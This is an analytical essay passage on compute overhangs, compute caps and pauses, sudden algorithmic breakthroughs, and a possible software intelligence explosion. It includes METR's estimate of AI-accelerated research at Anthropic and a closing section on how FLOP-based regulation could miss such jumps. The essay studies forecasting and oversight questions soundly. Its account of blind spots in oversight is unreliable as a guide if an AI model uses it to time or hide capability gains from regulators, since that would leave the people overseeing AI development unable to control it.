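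Even under a lower cap, companies would keep the chips they use to run existing models, and they could switch those chips to training if the agreement collapsed. The draft therefore also allows the coalition to limit how many AI chips manufacturers produce each year.

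## What an overhang is, and whether limits on compute create one

If companies kept chips while a cap was in force and could switch them to training if the agreement collapsed, those chips would be an overhang. *Taboo “compute overhang”* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that researchers define the term in several ways, and recommends avoiding it or defining it every time. The definition matters here because a limit on training can enlarge one kind of overhang and leave another unchanged.

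### Three kinds of overhang

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when developers finish the software. Nick Bostrom used the term in much the same way in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, to explain why AI might advance very quickly once it reached human level. We can call this a running overhang.

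*Taboo “compute overhang”* proposes another definition, how much larger developers could quickly make the largest training runs. This is a training overhang. A commenter on the post suggests a third definition, the possibility that one or a few insights would let developers build human-level AI with far less compute than the largest runs already use. This is a method overhang, and hippke's chess experiments measured one in hindsight.

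| Kind | What is idle | What releases it | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Chips doing other work, including the training cluster once training ends | A finished model | Number of copies the available chips could run |
| Training | Money and chips that developers don't put into their largest run | A decision to spend more, or the end of a legal limit | Largest run possible at short notice, divided by the largest actual run |
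| Method | Nothing visible: the chips are busy, but with inefficient methods | A discovery | Compute used now for an ability, divided by what the new method needs |

Outsiders can estimate the first two from chip sales and company budgets. Zach Stein-Perlman, in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), suggests measuring a training overhang in orders of magnitude of training compute. Nobody can measure a method overhang until someone finds the method. A method overhang also has no natural upper limit, since a very small computer might be enough for human-level AI if the methods were arbitrarily good. The concept is useful only for methods that researchers have a realistic chance of finding.

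### Why a late breakthrough might be sharper

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined a popular forecast that computers as powerful as the human brain would become cheap within a few decades, that human-level software would follow within about twenty years, and that human-level AI would therefore arrive before 2060. Sandberg explained their response in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), where "singularity" means runaway improvement that begins when AI reaches human level.

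Cheap hardware doesn't guarantee progress in AI software. When Sandberg wrote, computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, but AI had not improved as radically. Sandberg suggests that progress may depend on rare insights and on experiments that researchers must do one after another. In that case, 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten years.

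If hardware is the bottleneck, researchers will build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford a computer that is just fast enough. Running one copy will take nearly all their hardware, and further growth will have to wait for more chips. If software is the bottleneck, hardware will keep improving after it is fast enough. When someone has the missing insight, the same budget will pay for many copies, or for a much faster one, and these AIs can start improving AI immediately.

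The size of the running overhang then depends on the delay. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every d years, and the software arrives s years after a given budget could first pay for running one copy, that budget now pays for running 2^(s/d) copies. With a doubling time of two years, a ten-year delay gives 32 copies, and a thirty-year delay gives about 33,000.

Sandberg concludes that people who are optimistic about software should expect an early and fairly gradual transition, while pessimists should expect a late and abrupt one. He finds it hard to argue for a transition that is both late and smooth. A long period of disappointing AI research would therefore be a poor reason to relax.

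### A decade of heavy spending

The past decade looks much more like the case in which hardware is the bottleneck, since developers kept buying better chips and far more of them. In 2022, *AI and Compute* reported that excess demand had pushed graphics chips to two or three times their retail price. Most of those chips still went into personal computers, games and cryptocurrency mining. AI developers were therefore far from using all the world's hardware, but they were training close to the limit of what they could buy and connect.

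A participant in a LessWrong reading group (*Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*) on Bostrom's book thought that the hardware overhang had probably been used up. This was premature, at least for training. *Are we in an AI overhang?* (Jones, 2020) pointed out that GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in computation, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on capital investment. Jones thought they could afford models 100 to 1,000 times larger and worried that the first such project might be only months away.

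The scale-up took nearly three years. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 65 times as much as GPT-3. Jones had listed several possible obstacles, including the difficulty of connecting hundreds of thousands of chips and the limited supply of chips. The chips needed for GPT-3 were worth about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales, so several projects 100 times larger would have used up everything Nvidia made. One commenter added that Google and DeepMind had the money but did not believe that scaling would work so well. There was a training overhang, but developers used it up gradually over several years.

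The remaining training overhang is probably much smaller relative to current runs, because companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. Epoch AI estimated that a single large campus could have enough power by 2030 for a run of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 500 to 15,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. But campuses and power stations take years to build, so growth that depends on them is not an overhang that someone could release quickly.

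### Many copies from one training run

Training a current model takes far more computation than running one copy, so one copy needs only a small share of its developer's computers. Shulman and Sandberg assumed that if hardware was the bottleneck, the first powerful AI would need almost all of its developer's computers to run.

With N parameters and D tokens of data, training takes about 6ND FLOP and writing one token about 2N, so the training compute could produce 6ND/2N = 3D tokens, three times as many as the model read. If training lasted T seconds and each copy writes r tokens a second, the same cluster can afterwards run

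n = 3D/(T × r)

copies at once, provided the chips work as efficiently as they did in training. For 15 trillion tokens of data, 100 days of training and 40 tokens a second, n is about 130,000.

*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a LessWrong post about Meta's Llama 3, gives a larger number. Meta had a cluster of about 24,000 GPUs, and an H100 can produce about 2,000 tokens a second with the 70-billion-parameter version, enough for 50 copies per chip, or 1.2 million in total. The number is high partly because this model is small for such a cluster, which could train it in a week or two. Larger models usually train on more data, which raises D and therefore the number of copies for a given training time.

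A running overhang can therefore appear even when software isn't delayed, so even an early breakthrough might be less gradual than Shulman and Sandberg expected. Stein-Perlman notes that a single training run can produce an ability nobody had before, and anyone with the model's parameters can then run many copies. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can do AI research, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers.

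Counting copies exaggerates what they could achieve, though. Commenters on the Llama post object that identical copies would share the same blind spots, and that the world already has eight billion people. A model that reasons at length may also need ten times as many tokens per task, so the cluster would complete a tenth as many tasks. Running the copies also means taking chips away from paying customers.

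Capping training compute does not reduce this overhang, because companies would keep buying chips to serve customers. When someone trained a much better model within the cap, more hardware would be ready to run it.

### The claim that a pause stores up a jump

According to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI. A common objection is that a pause would only postpone progress and then release it all at once, leaving safety researchers less time to study each new level of ability and society less time to adapt.

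Stein-Perlman argues that this happens only if either the limit ends suddenly or someone evades it, and developers can then make up most of the lost progress.

A limit could end suddenly if it expired, if a court struck it down, or if a rival's progress frightened the government into repealing it. Jeffrey Heninger argues in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023) that a sudden and complete end is unlikely because governments find it easier to pass rules than to repeal them. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences temporarily banned experiments with recombinant DNA, and strict guidelines replaced the ban a year later. This is a good reason to expect national regulation to end gradually, but it applies less to a treaty between rivals, which could collapse as soon as one of them left.

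A country that cheats on a pause also catches up faster if it starts later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a country that secretly develops AI while the leader's AI stays frozen. The country catches up in 12 months if it starts immediately, but in slightly less than six if it waits two years, because its compute keeps growing in the meantime.

### How far developers could catch up

Stein-Perlman describes two simple models. In one, developers return at once to the path they would have followed without the pause. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a three-year pause leaves them three years behind permanently. Suppose the largest training run would normally grow fourfold a year, and governments hold it at 10²⁶ FLOP for three years:

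| Time since the cap began | No cap | Full catch-up | Old rate resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before 3 years | 6.4 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Just after 3 years | 6.4 × 10²⁷ | 6.4 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| 4 years | 2.6 × 10²⁸ | 2.6 × 10²⁸ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 6 years | 4.1 × 10²⁹ | 4.1 × 10²⁹ | 6.4 × 10²⁷ |

If training compute catches up fully to where it would have been without the cap, it jumps 64-fold when the cap ends. On Amodei's illustrative curve, that jump adds about 36 percentage points. If compute instead resumes growing at its old rate, there is no jump.

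Under a cap, developers would use each better method straight away in runs of the permitted size, so its benefit would arrive gradually rather than in the jump when the cap ended. The exception is a scale-dependent method, whose advantage grows with compute. If researchers invented one during the cap, and its advantage grew as fast as the Transformer's did over the LSTM, moving to runs 64 times larger would multiply that advantage by about five. The jump would then be equivalent to using about 320 times as much compute with the old method. A complete halt to training would also store up the scale-independent improvements until training resumed.

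A commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a LessWrong post that disputes the objection to pausing, estimates a far larger jump of 32,000-fold after three years. The estimate multiplies 64 for better chips, 64 for better methods and 8 for higher spending. But the figure for chips assumes three new generations of Nvidia chips in three years, each four times better than the last. If computing power per dollar instead doubles every two years and methods improve threefold a year, with the same rise in spending, the jump is about 610-fold. Better methods would already be in use under a cap, and leaving them out reduces the jump to about 23-fold.

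The chips would also have to exist. In the 64-fold example, cheaper hardware accounts for only a factor of 2.8, and companies would have to get the rest by buying more chips or taking them from other work. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that a pause would reduce demand for chips, investment in research, and the number of people entering the field. Commenters reply that companies would still want chips to run existing models. That reply has become stronger since 2023, when the post appeared, because AI companies now use many of their chips to serve customers. Reed reports the view that society could spend years learning to make better use of current models even if training stopped.

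### Whether progress feeds itself

Full catch-up also assumes that developers lose nothing by skipping the intermediate steps. Stein-Perlman thinks a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the developer had completed one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. New models also bring in revenue, attract staff, generate data and speed up research. A pause weakens all of these effects, so developers probably couldn't catch up completely.

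If slower growth in compute also slows progress in methods, as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, a limit on all research compute would be followed by a smaller jump. But a cap on individual runs would still let companies run more and more small experiments.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives a way to calculate partial catch-up. Its model covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. In the model, compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling the compute used for research doubles the speed of research. More capable AI speeds up research further.

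If the company stops for the first 12 months while its compute keeps growing, and then resumes with the same share of it, Gan's equations give the finishing time t, in months, as

2^(t/12) = 2^(18/12) + 2^(12/12) − 1

This gives a total of about 23 months, made up of the year-long pause and 11 months of development. Development would have taken 18 months without the pause, so the company finishes only five months late. It makes up more than half of the lost year by moving faster through every stage.

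Whether that is dangerous depends on how risk changes with the speed of progress. Gan finds that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the company later spends less time operating dangerous models. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the probability. These figures come from assumed levels of danger, and the result depends on the risk of each advance rising at most in proportion to speed. If the risk rises faster than that, an early pause could also make catastrophe more likely.

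### Evidence from other technologies

Heninger looked for jumps after pauses in several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, and it did not properly resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke the record. Records then rose very quickly for two years but did not quite return to the earlier trend.

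In a LessWrong discussion of the study, a commenter proposed warships as a counterexample. The Washington Naval Treaty limited them between the world wars, and the United States then built an enormous fleet. Heninger replied that the tonnage data were too unreliable to test this, and that countries mainly build warships in response to the international situation.

His search gives reason to doubt that a pause normally leads to a jump. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if an AI cap suddenly ended, because governments have rarely stopped an important technology while its main input kept improving rapidly. AI chips might improve more slowly during a pause, since AI companies are among their largest buyers, but a cap that let those companies keep serving customers would preserve much of that demand.

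### Ending a limit gradually

Governments could reduce the risk of a jump by planning how a limit will end. Stein-Perlman suggests raising a ceiling gradually or replacing it with safety tests for large training runs. In Gan's model, a limit on research compute could keep the company from catching up after a pause. After a year's pause, the company has four times as much compute, so it can follow its original path by using one eighth of that compute for research instead of one half. Any larger share would let it catch up.

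The same calculation applies to limits that idle no additional chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes making AI companies move compute from improving models to serving customers and safety research. In its illustration, the share used to improve models falls from 64% to 19%, while the share sitting idle stays at 7%. If the government suddenly repealed the rule, the company could more than triple the compute it uses to improve models without buying more chips.

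## Whether one discovery could turn existing computers into a sudden jump

Governments can soften the jump that follows a limit on compute by choosing how the limit ends. They have much less control over a method overhang, which exists whenever current methods use far more computation than better ones would need. Someone who found such a method might make AI far more capable within months, on chips that companies already own. The argument that this could happen depends on five claims:

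1. Methods far more efficient than today's exist.
2. Researchers can find one in a single step.
3. It works almost at once on existing hardware.
4. Its gain is large at the scale of today's training runs.
5. Nobody has already closed the gap in other ways.

If researchers find better methods one small piece at a time, ability may rise just as far as it would from a single discovery, but over many years. Whether a gain counts as a jump depends on the normal rate of progress. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, a discovery that cuts it tenfold brings about one year of progress at once, and a thousandfold cut brings three. At the older threefold rate, the same cuts bring 2.1 and 6.3 years of progress.

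### The brain as evidence of better methods

The human brain is the best evidence that much better methods are possible. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the brain uses a powerful learning algorithm that nobody yet understands. The algorithm must be fairly simple, because its design fits in the human genome. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million copies of roughly the same unit. People invented farming, computers and rockets with the same kind of brain that evolved on the African savannah.

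Byrnes expects researchers to find this algorithm or something like it eventually. He thinks it will overtake language models, which he believes will never be able to found and run a large company without help. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train and run an AI at human level and speed. He estimates that training would take less than a thousandth of the compute developers were using for language models in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's training compute is about 2 × 10²² FLOP, or $14,000 of computation at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices.

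This is a guess about an algorithm nobody has, and other estimates leave less room for improvement. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, a forum post that disputes similar claims, estimates that a brain performs the equivalent of 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP in its first 30 years. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so this is 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, or between a third of an A100 and about 30 A100s. The largest training runs now take at least 10²⁶ FLOP, so a method as efficient as the brain would reduce the computation needed by a factor of at least 10 to 1,000. At tenfold a year, ordinary progress could close a gap of that size in one to three years. The post adds that neural networks trained with 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP already have much of human intelligence, though not all of it.

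The post also gives a reason to doubt that the brain's method would run well on existing chips. The brain moves about as many bytes to and from memory as it performs operations, whereas a GPU can perform 100 to 1,000 times more operations than it can move bytes. A method that used memory as heavily could leave a GPU idle more than 99% of the time. That would cancel most of the saving in FLOP, and the developer might have to wait for a different kind of chip.

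### How large single discoveries have been

The brain is poor evidence of how quickly people could find its method. Neuroscientists have worked on the cortex for decades and, according to Byrnes, still have dozens of conflicting theories. The record of past discoveries is better evidence of how quickly people could find it.

In Amodei's figures, tenfold improvements are rare, and each equals about 13 of the common 1.2-fold improvements combined. Byrnes doubts that these multipliers are all real savings in training compute. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he points out that Amodei's estimate of fourfold a year would compound to about 16,000-fold in seven years. He thinks changes to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, have brought less than a tenfold gain.

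Part of the difference may be double counting. Suppose a company uses its chips at 60% of their rated speed, then buys many more and finds that slow connections between them reduce this to 40%. If its engineers restore the 60%, they have made training 1.5 times as efficient, but outsiders have already counted the extra chips as growth in compute. A gain like this does not reduce the FLOP needed to train a model.

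Byrnes also describes a large saving that came from several smaller ones. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. Nanochat, a recent small model, matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, about 600 times less. Byrnes roughly estimates that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning methods a factor of 5, better use of the chips a factor of 2.5 and better data a factor of 8. Each of these probably combines many smaller steps.

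Gundlach and colleagues describe a more uneven history, with long periods of small refinements and an occasional new design that matters far more than all of them. That better supports the possibility of a single large discovery, although in their data the support rests mainly on one example, the Transformer.

Reasoning training is the closest recent case. Epoch AI estimates that it improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. Companies applied the technique to existing pretrained models, using chips they already owned. But the estimate comes from science and mathematics tests with clear answers, where this kind of training works best, and the new models also need more computation for each answer. Epoch AI also thinks reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, so developers had to scale up pretraining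 before the technique was worth using.

One objection is that companies spending billions of dollars on AI would already have found a far better method if one existed. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have breakthroughs that could have happened many years earlier. He offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin, and compares finding a better method to proving the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had not done when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. He thinks an idea can take a lot of work to discover and still look simple afterwards.

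In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander roughly estimates the timing using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted s years will probably last about s more. In his version, the chance of waiting more than another t years is s/(s + t). Nine years have passed since the Transformer, so the formula gives a 50% chance of a comparable discovery within nine more years and a 25% chance within three. The formula doesn't include what researchers are working on, so it mainly shows that an early discovery would not be very surprising.

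### Putting a new method to use

ChatGPT came out five years after the Transformer. Alexander argues that most of that time went into scaling up, which companies have now done. A company that found an equally important method today could quickly apply an enormous amount of compute to it.

This is probably right about the chips, but scaling up also requires learning how to train the new design. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale a Transformer with SGD, an older training algorithm, when using more than 128 examples per step. Researchers took years to work out good settings for large Transformers, and for two of those years they followed a rule that made large models too big for their data. Byrnes suggests the mistake lasted so long because it did little harm until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs. A company with today's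 clusters could do those experiments much faster, but it would still have to do them. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many improvements look good in small runs but disappoint in large ones.

A new method's gain may also overlap with the gains of methods already in use. In Gundlach's small-scale experiments, the separate gains from all the changes between the LSTM and the modern Transformer multiply to 21.7-fold. The modern Transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, which is two thirds of the predicted gain on a logarithmic scale. A tenfold method that lost the same share would improve efficiency only 4.7-fold. If the new method instead replaces the old design altogether, its rough early version must compete with a design that thousands of people have refined.

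Byrnes's scenario largely avoids these delays. If training takes little compute, researchers can tune the method over many quick runs. He expects a full training run to take perhaps a couple of weeks. Once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, he thinks superintelligence would follow within about two years, after 0 to 30 person-years of further research. He compares this to AlphaZero, which was hard to bring to the level of a skilled human player but then needed very little extra work to become far better than any human.

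A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* replies that AlphaZero's last step probably took 30 to 300 times more compute. The commenter estimates that each tenfold increase in compute raised AlphaZero by two to four standard deviations on the scale of human players, and that a strongly superhuman program is about 5.5 standard deviations above a skilled player. The commenter expects AI that matches top humans to gain only about 1.2 standard deviations from each tenfold increase, so a gain of 5.5 would take about 38,000 times more compute. That is a serious obstacle if a human-level AI already needs a large data centre. If it needs one graphics card, as Byrnes believes, several companies already have enough chips for that increase.

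Competition from rivals would shorten the inventor's lead but wouldn't necessarily make the jump smaller. DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. If a much better method spread that quickly, AI ability would rise by the same amount, with more companies taking part. The jump would be smaller only if other improvements had already achieved part of what the new method would do.

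Alexander thinks this is likely for AI as a whole. Companies have little reason to risk money on a new approach while language models keep improving with scale. If that improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try the alternatives they already know about. Progress would then resume from where it left off, with the new method preventing a slowdown without causing a jump.

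### Why a late discovery could be sharper

Methods that help more at larger scale make this less reassuring. In Forethought's example, a method would give a 3-fold gain if found today but a 100-fold gain if found later, when training runs are much larger.

We can work out a similar case. Suppose the method's gain grows as the square root of the compute used with it. After training compute has grown a thousandfold, the gain is

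3 × √1,000 ≈ 95

If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, this takes five years. A company that finds the method today gets a threefold gain immediately, and the gain then doubles every year as its runs grow. After five years the gain is about 95-fold, but people have had five years to notice and adapt. If nobody finds the method until then, the same 95-fold gain arrives all at once, with the first large run that uses it.

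The result depends heavily on how fast the gain grows:

| How the gain changes with each tenfold increase in compute | Gain after a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|
| Stays the same | 3-fold |
| Grows by 15%, as Krajewski and colleagues estimate for mixture-of-experts | 4.6-fold |
| Multiplies by 2.4, as for the Transformer over the LSTM | about 40-fold |
| Multiplies by 3.2 (the square root of ten) | 95-fold |

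A large stock of chips therefore makes the late discovery of a method like the Transformer much more abrupt, but it makes little difference for one like mixture-of-experts.

However, a gain that grows with scale also makes a long delay in finding the method less likely, because researchers running large experiments could hardly miss even a poor version of it. The main exceptions are methods that make small models worse. Gundlach and colleagues warn that such methods may exist. A sharp jump is most plausible if a method looks useless in ordinary experiments but someone still has a reason to try it in a large one.

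### Whether AI researchers could find such methods on fixed hardware

AI systems that do research could make such discoveries more common. Companies could run huge numbers of them, and better methods would make these AI researchers more capable. If progress accelerated this way without any new chips, it would be a software intelligence explosion. AI systems on existing computers would become much more capable through a rapid series of discoveries, and no single discovery would have to be very large.

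The main objection is that researchers need computation to test their ideas. Tom Davidson examines it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using a formula that economists developed for labour and capital:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed at which methods improve, K is the compute available for research and L is the amount of thinking that humans and AIs put into it. The weight α reflects the importance of compute, and Davidson sets it at one half. The substitution parameter, ρ, describes how well more thinking can make up for a shortage of compute. At ρ = 0, each doubling of L speeds up progress by the same factor, without limit. If ρ is negative, progress approaches a ceiling, however many AI researchers there are and however clever they become. With compute fixed at K = 1, the ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ) times the original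 speed:

| ρ | Speed with 1,000 times as much thinking | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 4.9 times | 5.7 times |
| −0.2 | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 32 times | None |

Davidson quotes an argument from Epoch AI based on a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing, which implies that ρ is about −0.4. Epoch AI argued that if AI research is similar, an explosion would fizzle out before methods became ten times as efficient. Economists' estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15.

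Davidson thinks a value between −0.2 and 0 is more likely for AI research. The economic studies typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes about twofold, so applying them to a thousandfold change means extrapolating far beyond their data. They also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI systems doing research could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey Davidson cites, the median estimate from eight human AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

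He also replies that researchers need experiments, and better methods reduce the compute each experiment needs. If methods become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. This argument works only if small experiments are informative enough, which is less certain for methods that help mainly at large scale.

Anson Ho describes another bottleneck, a fixed supply of training compute, in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI. Forecasters commonly describe the payoff from research with a number r, where doubling all the research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, AI researchers who improve their own methods can keep accelerating. Ho thinks the usual estimates of r assume too slow a rate of past progress, which makes this acceleration look less likely than it should. But the payoff in those estimates also includes gains that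 came from using the Transformer in ever larger training runs. AI researchers with a fixed amount of training compute couldn't repeat those gains.

They could still find methods that work very well at the current scale. Ho suspects this is hard, because otherwise human researchers would already have found them. He is less sure about better data, which may allow large gains without larger training runs. Forethought suggests an explosion might also be more likely if it starts after compute has grown much further, because researchers could then explore many methods that are useless at today's scale.

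Despite these disagreements, their forecasts are fairly close. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute will at some point rise 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. Ho gives about a 15% chance that methods will improve by that much within a year. At Ho's tenfold annual rate, that much progress would take five years.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

Some evidence on AI-assisted research now comes from inside Anthropic. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how fast the company was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR estimates that the models' scores on a combined index of tests have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or 1.4 times as fast when it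 includes models from other developers. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

These results are uncertain, and outsiders can check little of the reasoning behind them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative because publishing it could help other developers. Lorica adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

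METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But Anthropic may have used more compute for experiments, so it may not have achieved the acceleration on fixed hardware. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the company had strong reason to use more, because if AI helps researchers produce twice as many ideas, testing them all takes about twice as much compute.

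Tadepalli uses a model in which the speed of progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labour and research compute both double, progress is twice as fast. If only labour doubles, progress is about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.55). On this model, AI's direct contribution falls from 80% of the acceleration to 44%, and the extra compute accounts for another 36%. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration is about 1.67-fold. With research compute held constant, we estimate that the same AI help would have made progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

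This correction assumes that Anthropic increased its research compute as much as Tadepalli thinks it should have. If the company couldn't get enough chips, AI deserves more of the credit. The equation is also a version of Davidson's formula with ρ = 0, which has no ceiling, so it can't be used to test whether one exists. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic can buy more chips during that year, so this finding is weak evidence about what AI researchers could do without additional chips.

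### What a regulator counting FLOP would see

Suppose a company discovers a method with a 95-fold gain at 10²⁶ FLOP and uses it in a training run of that size. The run is above the European threshold, so the company must notify the Commission. It would report 10²⁶ FLOP, although the old method would have needed 9.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP to produce an equally good model. The Commission would know that a large run was under way but would learn about the jump only from tests of the model.

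Other developers could then use the method to match the older 10²⁶ FLOP models with far less compute. If the gain were 95-fold at every scale, they would need about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a tenth of the European threshold. If the gain grew as the square root of compute, they would need 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half the threshold. Either way, their runs would be below both the European and the American thresholds. A method whose gain grew with compute would still favour the largest companies, because the gain would be only about 21-fold in the smaller runs.

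A new kind of post-training might be even harder to notice. Early reasoning training, for example, greatly improved results while adding very little to the total FLOP count. A register of chips would be more useful for judging how large a jump could be, because it would show how much hardware could adopt a new method, though it could not show when someone would find one.

Some signs of a jump would appear before the large training run. A careful developer tests a new method at several sizes first, and an unusually steep scaling curve would suggest that the gain will grow with scale. Regulators could require companies to report the results of these tests, although small tests would not reveal a method that helps only at very large scale. Regulators could also ask how much compute companies use for research and how much of that research AI systems do.

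The speed of progress is another early sign. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy that is not measured in FLOP. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met it. Four days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based mainly on what it expected from future models.

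Even this sign reached the public late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early-warning threshold by mid-July, almost four months before METR published the review. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low. But METR could judge this only because Anthropic had given it access to private data. A regulator without similar access would have to wait for the company to announce that its models had crossed the threshold.

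If Byrnes is right, none of these measures would give much warning. He expects the new kind of AI to be obscure and less useful than language models until shortly before it becomes superintelligent, and its developers may never release the early versions. Tens of thousands of people and organisations could then afford to train it, so he thinks knowing what every large data centre was doing would help governments only slightly. Governments would have to monitor researchers who experiment with small models and publish their code, which Byrnes considers too unlikely to be worth discussing.
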